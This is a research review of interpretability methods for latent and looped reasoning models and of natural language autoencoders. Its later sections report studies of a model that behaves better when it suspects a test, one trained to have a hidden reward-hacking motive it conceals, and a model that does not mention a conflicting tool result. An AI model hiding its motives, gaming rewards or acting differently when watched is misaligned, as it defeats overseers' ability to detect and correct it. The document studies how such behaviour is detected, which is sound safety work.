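As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an SAE trained on the vectors that Coconut or CODI feeds back. SAEs described as reasoning SAEs are generally trained on text. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) trains one on 108 million tokens that include written chains of thought. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trains a 256-feature SAE on GPT-2 Medium's activations on reasoning prompts, averaged over each prompt.

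The closest thing to an SAE study of CODI is an informal analysis in the blog post *Latent reasoning sprint 4*, which used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the model's vectors vary most. The first direction pointed to the marker that ends latent reasoning, and the first two together separated even-numbered steps from odd-numbered ones. Neither direction stands for an intermediate result. An SAE would probably also use some features to represent a step's position, and promoted tokens describe such features badly.

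An earlier post in the series, *Latent reasoning sprint 2*, reports that a tuned lens trained on CODI's latent vectors failed on activations from outside CODI. This suggests that SAEs trained on text would also fit latent steps poorly, but the evidence is weak because the lens may have failed only because it fitted the narrow set of maths problems it was trained on.

The studies of Coconut and CODI therefore suggest that, on short arithmetic problems, the tokens read from a whole vector often match the intermediate result the model is using. They don't show that a label for a single feature would be right. Three-step arithmetic would be a good test, because the correct values are known. A researcher could train an SAE on the latent vectors, label its features by their promoted tokens, and check whether a feature labelled "16" is active when the second result is 16 and inactive when it is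 15 or 17.

Most of the models studied have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and nearly all learned latent reasoning from written solutions. Liang and Pan found signs that training on written solutions makes the vectors readable. Late intermediate values still appeared in the readout when they stopped matching the latent model's activations to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also stopped training the model on written reasoning.

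## Experiments on models that repeat the same layers

A looped model sends the vector at each position through the same layers several times before it writes a token, and each pass is called a loop. The text that activates a feature can't show in which loop the feature was active, so labelling the feature depends more on information from the vectors themselves.

Ouro, a public looped model, is trained in a way that makes its vectors readable as tokens at the end of every loop, which matters for labels. The training loss for Huginn, another public looped model, is computed only from the final output.

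### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. The first two layers, the prelude, turn the text into vectors, e. The next four, the core, repeat. The last two, the coda, prepare the result for the unembedding. With r loops, the calculation is

s_0 = random numbers

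s_i = core(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

logits = unembedding(coda(s_r))

The core receives e again in every loop, so the vectors that pass between loops don't have to preserve the text. The number of loops varied at random during training and averaged 32.

Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced, repeats its whole stack of layers. The version with 2.6 billion parameters has 48 layers and runs them four times. The text enters only once, at the start. After each loop the model applies its unembedding, and training scores all four predictions:

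loss = p_1 ℓ_1 + p_2 ℓ_2 + p_3 ℓ_3 + p_4 ℓ_4 − βH

Here ℓ_t is the next-token loss after loop t, and p_t is the probability of stopping after that loop. A small added component called the exit gate estimates these probabilities. H is larger when they are more even, and β sets how much H counts. Zhu and colleagues explain that without H, nearly all the probability would shift to the last loop. The earlier loops would then get little training in producing readable vectors.

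### Two readouts of Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden reasoning steps in Huginn. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran it for 16 loops. They then read the vector after every layer with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs the vector through the coda before the unembedding, as the model does after its last loop.

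The two readouts often gave different tokens for the same vector. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave tokens such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse" in one example, while the coda lens gave "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". After the first core layer, the coda lens gave "answer" and "clarification", while the logit lens gave mostly digits. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer may differ from the others because its output has to suit both the next loop and the coda.

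The test for step-by-step reasoning used 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked step by step, "6" should rise in the token rankings before "7". Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. The two swapped places at around the sixth loop in most examples, which could mean that the model reconsiders its answer.

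These findings are only weak evidence against hidden steps. Huginn answered 19% of the problems correctly, so it may not have a reliable method for them. The experiment also compared the two results with the word "the", which almost any digit should outrank in an arithmetic problem. An unrelated digit would have been a better baseline. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their tools may have missed a subtler chain of thought. Extra loops helped little on GSM8K's school maths problems, though. Accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% with written reasoning.

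### A separate lens for each loop

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the Jacobian lens, which maps a vector forward by its average effect on a later vector. They counted each use of a layer as a separate layer, so Ouro has 192 layers and Huginn, with 16 loops, has 68. For comparison, they tested Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers.

A lens aimed at the final output, as in an ordinary model, showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops. Lenses fitted separately for each loop, and aimed at the end of that loop, showed meaningful content in the same three loops. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the first loop gave "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". The second gave "Italy", which isn't in the riddle, and so did the last two.

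The first lens missed "Italy" because it averages effects over many texts, and effects in different directions cancel out. In the toy model from earlier, suppose the last layer adds the third number to the second in half of all texts and subtracts it in the other half. The toy feature then changes the logit of "tax" by either 1.0 or −0.6. The first lens averages these changes to 0.2, the same result as if the last layer did nothing.

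In Ouro, the problem arises between loops. Wang and Reid argue that each loop converts its conclusions into a form close to tokens, because training scores them at the end of each loop, and that the next loop converts them back in a way that a single averaged matrix can't reproduce. They tested this by mapping vectors from the second loop to the third. The mapping lost "Italy", although both loops represented it. Over a similar number of layers in Qwen, the mapping preserved "Italy", even though the mapped vector was less similar overall to the actual one than in Ouro.

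In Huginn, a lens can decode content only from about the last two loops before its target. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appeared in loops 2 and 3 through a lens aimed at loop 4, in loop 7 through one aimed at loop 8, and in loops 14 and 15 through one aimed at the final output. With the last lens alone, the model would have seemed to find the answer only at the end. Similarly, word-like content seemed to build up from loop to loop when Wang and Reid used just four lenses, but with a lens for every loop, it stayed roughly level after the first few loops until the coda.

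"Tokyo" stays readable because Huginn keeps recomputing it from the text. When the researchers stopped feeding the text back in at loop 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. A feature that is active in all 16 loops may therefore represent one result that the model recomputes 16 times.

For an easy question about which city has the Eiffel Tower, Ouro's top token was already "Paris" after the first loop. Wang and Reid conclude from such examples that the model settles on an answer later for harder questions. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found no such pattern on maths problems. The number of times the top token changed during the loops differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five difficulty levels.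 The two results may be compatible, because most words in a written solution are probably easy to predict even if the problem is hard.

### How readable the vectors are

Wang and Reid also measured readability with the logit lens, which needs no fitting. They recorded the probability it gave to the token the model wrote next, averaged over all positions in eight prompts and the model's replies.

| Where they read the vector | Average probability of the actual next token |
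|---|---|
| Ouro, end of each loop | 0.61–0.65 |
| Huginn, core layers from about the third loop on | 0.02–0.045 |
| Huginn, after the coda | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layer 36 of 64 | 0.003 |

A random guess would score about 0.00001, so even Huginn's low scores are far above chance. Ouro's vectors are highly readable only at the ends of loops, where the top token matched the actual next token at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with 1% to 7% in the middle of a loop.

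These figures measure how closely a vector matches the next word, but that match may have little to do with the reasoning the vector carries. In one prompt, Ouro had to describe a match without naming the sport. While it was writing "describe the atmosphere at a big", the Jacobian lens gave "football" a probability of 0.50 in the middle of the third loop. Such a vector scores almost nothing for predicting the next word, even though its content is clear.

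Ouro often reaches its final choice of the next word before most of its loops have run. Olszowiec and colleagues compared eight looped models, applying each model's own output layers after every loop to see which token it would predict. In six of them, including four versions of Ouro, the prediction after one loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers. In Huginn, the share was 33% after one loop and reached 90% after 8 to 11 loops.

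Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's vectors are weakly readable at every loop because the number of loops varied in training, so the model had to be able to produce output after any of them. The coda complicates this explanation, because training requires the vector after each loop to be usable by the coda, not directly by the unembedding. Wang and Reid also found the logit lens most accurate after the last core layer of each loop, where Lu and colleagues found it useless. The difference may arise because one study used chat prompts and the other used arithmetic.

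### Changing what the model says

Tokens could be readable without affecting a model's output, so Wang and Reid also repeated the experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in Claude. In the "verbal report" test, they replaced the lens direction for the item a model was about to name with the direction for a different item. The new item was among the five most likely answers in 98% of trials in Huginn (124 of 126), 80% in Ouro and 69% in Qwen.

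A related test gave Huginn its worst result. The researchers added a concept the model was not computing, such as lightning, and asked the model what it was thinking of. None of the 97 concepts reached Huginn's top 100 tokens at any strength. Ouro gave the added concept as its top answer 31% of the time. At the highest strength, "lightning" rose from 7,524th to 8th place in Ouro, but only from 15,969th to 3,151st in Huginn.

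The 98% result means that changing the lens direction redirects a word Huginn is already about to output, but the 0 out of 97 result means that adding a direction is not enough to introduce a new idea into its output. Neither figure measures the share of Huginn's internal states that tokens can describe.

Wang and Reid link Ouro's success on the second test to training that scores every loop, since Ouro was the only one of their three models trained that way. But Ouro and Huginn differ in many other ways. For example, Huginn rebuilds its vectors from the unchanged text in every loop, which might erase the added concept. Scoring every loop is also probably not the only way to get this ability, because Claude could report added concepts in the original study, which Wang and Reid describe as a study of a standard transformer.

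The effect of an intervention also depends on which loops it covers. In another test, swapping a concept in the middle of Ouro's reasoning changed 38% of answers when the swap covered loops 2 to 4, but 21% when it covered only loop 2. Removing a single concept's direction in loop 2 left all 42 answers correct, because later loops rebuilt the concept. Removing ten directions at each position instead left only 6 of the 42 correct. Ablating a feature in one loop can therefore make it look irrelevant even when the model uses it.

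### Small models with known steps

Comparing Huginn with Ouro can't isolate the effect of scoring every loop because the models differ in too many other ways, and nobody knows the correct intermediate steps for either model. Researchers do know the correct steps for small models trained on artificial tasks. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow links around a ring of 16 numbered nodes and report the node they reached. They scored only the output after the last loop during training.

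In a model with four layers and eight loops, linear probes found the intermediate nodes appearing in order over successive loops in most training runs. The model also used these nodes, because when the researchers copied in vectors from a prompt with a different starting node, it completed that prompt's walk instead. But for each number of loops, the logit lens tracked every step in only one training run. The vectors can therefore contain a real chain of steps that the unembedding doesn't fully reveal. Sesodia and colleagues suggest this partly explains why Lu and colleagues, who trained no probes, found so little in Huginn.

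Another experiment tested the effect of adding a next-token loss at intermediate layers of an ordinary 32-layer model. With the loss only on the final output, probes found nearly all the nodes at layer 25 or later. With extra losses at layers 8, 16 and 24, the nodes began to appear at layer 10 or 16. So the extra losses seem to affect when the model works out its steps as well as how readable they are. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions needed different learning rates and only two of the five runs with the extra losses solved the task.

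Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, also trained small looped models only on final answers, but in one of their two designs the logit lens recovered the correct intermediate result after every loop. In this design, the number of loops depended on the length of the question, whereas in the models of Sesodia and colleagues it was always the same. A vector that encodes an intermediate result in a long question would encode the final answer to a shorter one, so training on both would make it readable with the logit lens.

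This explanation doesn't cover Liang and colleagues' second design, in which the intermediate results were readable at positions where the model never had to give an answer. Scoring a vector as a token is therefore one way to make it readable, but a model can also develop readable vectors without their being scored this way.

### From whole vectors to features

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an SAE trained on a looped model, so any conclusion about feature labels must be inferred from results on whole vectors. Such inferences can be wrong because a readable vector can contain unreadable features, and a feature with clear promoted tokens can be a small part of a vector that looks meaningless.

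The most likely consequence is that a feature's promoted tokens depend on where the lens is aimed. Suppose an SAE had a feature for Italy in the middle of Ouro's second loop. A lens aimed at the end of that loop would probably list "Italy" among the promoted tokens, but one aimed at the final output might list only punctuation. Given the second list, an explainer model would label the feature as punctuation, or a researcher might conclude that the feature has no meaning. For Huginn, the lens should point no more than about two loops ahead. The same lens can be used for every loop, because the matrices that Wang and Reid fitted for different loops were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) when the distance to the target was the same.

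Training for readability may also produce labels that are clear but uninformative. At the end of an Ouro loop, the vector mostly points to the next word, so the promoted tokens would often show that word but not the reasoning behind it. Features from the middle of a loop might reveal more of the reasoning.

Adding the loop number to a label would help only a little, because the same loop number can correspond to different steps in different problems. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) shows a small looped model advancing about one node per loop on one walk and about two per loop on another.

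Some features may have no suitable tokens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use the vectors of Ouro-family models to predict whether the eventual answer will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a probe would rate the correct one higher about 76% of the time, while the model's confidence in its tokens did little better than chance. On a second set of questions, the probes' advantage was too small to be certain. If an SAE found a feature that tracked correctness, the tokens it promoted would probably not reveal this. The Jacobian lens also misses anything that the model represents but is not currently using to choose its next token.

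Wang and Reid's method of rebuilding each vector from up to 50 lens directions, each tied to a token, is the closest substitute for an SAE. It explained 21.5% of the variance in Ouro, 10.2% in Huginn and 4.3% in Qwen. The three models rank in the same order for readability, which fits the idea that training for readability brings more of a model's activity close to tokens. Even in Ouro, these directions left almost four-fifths of the variance unexplained.

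## Ways to label features without relying on their tokens

Researchers can also label a feature by using facts they already know about the input, by looking at the feature's effects on other features, or by training a model to describe vectors in words. None of these methods needs a readable token where the feature is active, so each might work at a latent step, but nearly all the tests so far have used ordinary models.

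### Protein features and biological records

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as one token. Only about 20 amino acids are common, and most proteins contain nearly all of them, so a list of the tokens that activate a feature reveals very little about it. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) labelled SAE features of the protein model ESM-2 using Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists have marked binding sites, structural motifs and other regions of known proteins.

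They compared each feature with 433 kinds of region. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that lie inside a region of the right kind. Recall is the share of those regions in which the feature is active at least once. The match score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Feature 7653 shows why they counted whole regions for recall. It is active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Counted by position, its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02, but counted by region both are 1. The label "tyrosine recombinase domain" is still too broad, because it leaves out which two positions activate the feature. Labels can also be too narrow. Three features matched the record for one family of barrel-shaped structures, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611, but the last two are also active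 on other barrels.

Simon and Zou accepted a match if F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. Up to 2,548 features per layer passed, compared with at most 46 neurons. They also shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs on the result. Hundreds of the new features activated on one particular amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Fuzzing scores barely differed between a large trained language model and a random one, so matching features to known facts is a better way to distinguish trained models from random ones.

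Some apparent errors are gaps in the database. Feature 939 was strongly active on a protein that has no "Nudix box" annotation in Swiss-Prot, but a second database, InterPro, lists one there.

Later studies changed the model or the source of the facts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same matching method to a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters instead of 8 million. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) returned to the smaller version in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*. They described the protein's shape around each amino acid with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends, and trained a classifier to predict from these where a feature is active. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described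 every feature in an SAE for another protein model.

| Study | Features in the SAE | Share with a label | What counts as a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | 10,240 per layer | 25% in the best layer, under 20% overall | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot concept |
| *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* | 20,480 | At most 13% | The same |
| Setlur and colleagues | 10,240 per layer | 87–95% | Predicts activation better than chance |
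| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* | 16,384 | 100% | GPT-5 agents wrote a description |

The share of features left without a label depends mostly on how strict the criterion is. The larger ESM-2 model had features for 233 of 476 biological concepts, compared with 72 to 95 for the small one, but at least 87% of the larger model's features matched none. Setlur and colleagues' high figure comes from a test of statistical significance, which they point out doesn't measure how well the shape predicts activation. A feature is typically active on about 1% of a protein's positions, so a classifier that was right on only 5% of its picks would be five times better than chance and could pass. A language model can write a description of anything, which makes GPT-5's full coverage less impressive.

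These labels still depend partly on human language or on tokens. People chose the names in Swiss-Prot, and a feature for something biologists have never recorded gets no name. The shape method needs no names, but its 44 numbers include the rough mix of amino acids nearby, which is information about tokens. It also outputs a classifier, which someone would still have to put into words.

### Chess and Othello features

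Board games offer a more complete set of facts, because a program can work out the whole board from the list of moves. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small models, one for chess and one for Othello, that had learned to continue lists of moves without ever receiving a picture of the board. One chess feature is active when the player to move has a knight on f3. The knight may have arrived ten moves earlier, so the latest tokens may not mention it. Another feature is active when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board.

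For chess, the possible labels are 768 facts, each stating that one of the 12 kinds of piece is on one of the 64 squares. A feature gets a fact as its label if the fact is true in at least 95% of the positions where the feature is active. The researchers check the labels on 1,000 new games by rebuilding each board from the labels of the active features and calculating F1 against the real board.

*From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports such scores for eight types of SAE on an Othello model, all chosen to have about 219 features active at a time. The scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so even when the board is known perfectly, the quality of the labels depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. These scores don't measure how many features lack a label, because a modest number of good features could rebuild the board even if thousands of others matched nothing. Karvonen and colleagues found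 that many features reflected only surface properties, such as the presence of certain tokens.

A fact can also be true whenever a feature is active without being what the feature represents. *From States to Dynamics* includes empty squares among its facts. Suppose an Othello feature is active only in the first few moves of a game. The corners are always empty then, so the rule would give the feature four labels about empty corners, though "early in the game" would be a better label. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on which facts they thought to include.

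The same method could label features at latent steps if the problems were artificial. In the calculations that Liang and Pan gave to small CODI models, a program can compute every intermediate value, so it could check whether a feature at the second latent step is active exactly when the first result is 14. With 10,000 features, 50 possible values and six steps, the program would compare 3 million combinations. Some would match by chance, so each match would need confirming on new problems. Nobody appears to have tried this. For an open-ended question, such as whether a contract is fair, nobody has a list of correct intermediate facts to check the features against.

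### Labels from a feature's place in a circuit

A feature can also be labelled by its connections. Liu and Deng did this when they identified query specialists and key hubs from a model's weights. A fuller account would cover which features drive a given feature and which ones it drives.

Suppose the toy feature labelled "cold weather" is active at 1.0 on the vector (2, 0, 1), as before, and adds its decoder direction (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A feature in a later layer has the encoder direction (0, 0, 2) and the bias −1.5, and nothing changes the vector in between. The later feature is active at 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. The estimated effect of the first feature on the second is its activation times the product of the two directions:

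1.0 × (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.8

The unembedding doesn't use the third number, so the promoted tokens don't reveal this link. Ablating the first feature tests the estimate. The third number falls to 0.6 and the later feature's score falls by 0.8 to −0.3, so ReLU sets its activation to 0. The activation therefore falls by only 0.5.

Anthropic's researchers map such links in real models with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each active feature contributed to a particular output. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the code tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

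In the graph, features labelled "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question. When it wrote the answer, its attention drew on both this early result and an "ends in 92" feature at the tool's output, but more strongly on the early result.

Without any labels, the graph would still show that something the model computed before the tool call outweighed what the tool returned, which is a useful description of the feature's role. But the graph's shape doesn't show that the feature stands for the ending of a number. A problem with the answers 637 and 638 could produce the same graph. The labels that show what features stand for usually come from tokens, so a label based on a feature's neighbours inherits any mistakes in their labels. If each neighbour's label has an 80% chance of being right, and the new label depends on three of them, all three are right only about half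 the time.

A graph also describes one output on one prompt, and the same feature may do something else on another prompt. To label a feature this way, a researcher would need to find it playing the same role in many graphs and then ablate it to confirm that role.

Interventions can still separate features that are active on the same tokens. Simon and Zou compared features that are active on glycine, an amino acid. Some are active on any glycine, and others where glycine occurs at every third position, as in collagen. When they turned up the second group at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another one three positions later. Turning up the general glycine features affected only the position itself. The label "glycine" would fit both groups, but "repeats glycine every three positions" fits only the second. When Setlur and colleagues removed features tied to a particular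 shape, the model's predictions of which parts of the protein touch each other shifted in the matching direction.

Circuits may be easier to trace through latent steps than through written ones. A model writes by picking one token at a time, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Coconut doesn't pick tokens between latent steps, so gradients run from the answer back to the question, and its training relies on this. A researcher could use these gradients to estimate how much a feature at the second latent step contributes to one at the fifth.

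This is still conjecture, because no SAEs have been published for Coconut or CODI, and the tests so far are coarser. Liang and Pan restored correct answers by patching whole latent vectors, and LSTR's developers removed features without checking what those features meant. A circuit label at a latent step would also have few reliably labelled neighbours to start from, so it would have to be built inwards from the question and the answer.

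### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. Where an SAE rebuilds a vector from a few active features, an NLA rebuilds it from a few paragraphs of text. It needs three copies of the language model:

1. The target is a frozen copy. It reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one position, usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
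2. The activation verbaliser (AV) gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The recorded activation replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The AV never gets the original text.
3. The AV writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
4. The activation reconstructor (AR), a copy without the later layers, reads the description and nothing else, and outputs a vector.
5. Training rewards the AV when this vector is close to the original and adjusts the AR to bring it closer.

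If h is the activation and z is the description, training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean activation‖²

Always guessing the mean activation gives an FVE of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. An AV that starts as a plain copy of the model writes nonsense, because it has never had a vector from a middle layer among its inputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. They trained the AV to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the AR to produce the activations from the summaries. This training alone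 gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In some early experiments without this stage, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model also helps keep the text readable.

The method doesn't use the token at the position it describes, but it still relies heavily on language. The AV learned to write from human text, and another model's guesses about what language models track shaped its first descriptions.

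### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, in one of Anthropic's own tests, the AV wrote that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a specific source that did not appear in the text. If the AV often uses that title for texts on this subject, the AR can learn to associate it with the subject, and the false claim will improve the reconstruction.

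Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured the loss again. Deleting true claims raised the loss most on average, but deleting false claims related to the subject raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to tell whether an individual claim was true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a released NLA in two ways, using its AR as the judge. The AR ranked the right description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original description above a copy with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. The second test assumes that the AV's original wording was true, which it often isn't, so the AV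 rather than the AR may be responsible for some of the failures. Even so, a high FVE is weak evidence for any single sentence in a description.

The AV and AR could also have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a reader would miss. Shuffling the points of a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly for the Claude models, which is evidence against such a code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between the score from an AR trained alongside the AV and the score from an independent AR, which would not share the code.

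Editing a description is a more direct test. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit". The AV's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the AR, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

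A second edit avoids this problem. A system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit named no number. The behaviour was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

### Suspicions that a model doesn't write down

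Anthropic uses NLAs mainly to check its models before release. Many of these checks are staged scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6's responses. For each response, they obtained NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens and flagged the whole transcript if a grader model found that any of them referred to an evaluation.

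Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a flagged share of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users who had allowed training on their data. It moved in the expected direction when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. It also fell or stayed level in all 11 evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic, though some changes were within the noise.

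These percentages don't show how often the model believes it is in a test. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so if they were independent, flagging only 0.6% of descriptions would flag 26% of transcripts. Some flagged descriptions are also weak evidence of belief, such as one that called a problem "consistent with swebench task format". The comparison with ordinary conversations is better evidence, because the same rule applied to both.

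The method also misses cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA revealed it. The 50 random tokens mostly fell outside the relevant part of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

### Searching for a hidden motive

In another test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that these habits matched documented biases.

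Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. SAE features didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Both tools were trained only on general text, without the invented documents.

The comparison is not quite even, because the AV began as a copy of the model under investigation. Its weights already contained what that model had learned about the biases, so it might have decoded only "chocolate" from the activation and supplied the connection from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an AV could in principle infer more than an activation contains. Testing an AV copied from a version of the model that had not been trained on the documents would help show whether this happened.

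### Errors and attempts to reduce them

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text, and more training did not make them rarer. The descriptions got the general theme right more often than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and check important findings by other means. The error rate for statements about a model's reasoning is unknown, because researchers cannot check those statements against the text.

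*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests several changes on Qwen3-8B. The modified AV reads activations from 28 layers at once, along with a summary of earlier positions. For a short period at the end of training, another model rewards the AV's true claims and penalises its false ones. This made statements about the text considerably more accurate. In an earlier run that used the same reward throughout, the AV avoided errors mainly by becoming vague.

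They also found that better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how the model might have solved a maths problem. The NLA with the highest FVE may therefore not be the best one for labelling.

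### Models that answer questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers, called activation oracles, to answer specific questions, such as whether a text is positive. An oracle learns from about a million examples whose answers are known from the text. These include questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no questions, and questions about which words come just before or after the activation.

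The researchers tested the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The word was not in the text, so the oracle must have gotten it from the activations. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

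But the wording of a question can suggest its answer. An oracle asked whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian can give a plausible reply without using the activation. An NLA gets no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own simple oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 points.

Both kinds of describer did poorly on a test with ordinary behaviour and no planted secret. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected cases where a model did something unexpected and tested which prompt edits stopped it. In 26 of 30 attempts at one case, Gemma 3 27B misread what a function called randomNum returns. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30. Another model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and did no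 better with an activation oracle, an NLA or labelled SAE features than with the transcript alone.

The descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A label may therefore describe a vector's contents accurately without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

### From whole vectors to single features

NLAs describe a whole activation, and a feature is only one small part of it. An activation oracle can take a feature's decoder direction as input, but adding feature descriptions to its training gave mixed results. SAEVerbalizer was built specifically to write feature labels from decoder directions.

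A label could also describe the difference that a feature makes. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version with a secret word. An NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested, and extra training on such differences improved the results.

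Removing a feature with activation a and decoder direction d subtracts a × d from the model's activation. NLAs rescale every vector to the same length before describing it, so an NLA given only this difference would receive the same input, d, in every context. The result would be one description per feature, much like an ordinary label, but from a vector unlike the full activations the AV was trained to describe. Describing the full activations with and without the feature separately and comparing the texts would avoid that problem, but the AV's wording varies between attempts, so random differences could easily hide the effect of one small feature.

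### Describing a latent step

No published NLA or activation oracle appears to have described the vectors that Coconut or CODI feeds back. In the nearest test, Bazzani and Mossing made Qwen3-8B answer maths problems at once, so that any intermediate reasoning stayed inside the model, and had an AV describe the model's activations just before the answer. Another model then judged whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as "using Vieta's formula". An AV might name a plausible method from the type of problem alone, so this doesn't show that the model used it.

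An existing NLA would probably not fit Coconut or CODI, because most NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through a model, while Coconut and CODI feed back vectors from the final layer. A researcher could train a new NLA, since the main stage of training needs only vectors. The first stage needs text, which the teacher's written steps could supply for CODI. Most Coconut and CODI models are also very small. An AV copied from GPT-2 might not write useful descriptions, so a larger model might have to replace it.

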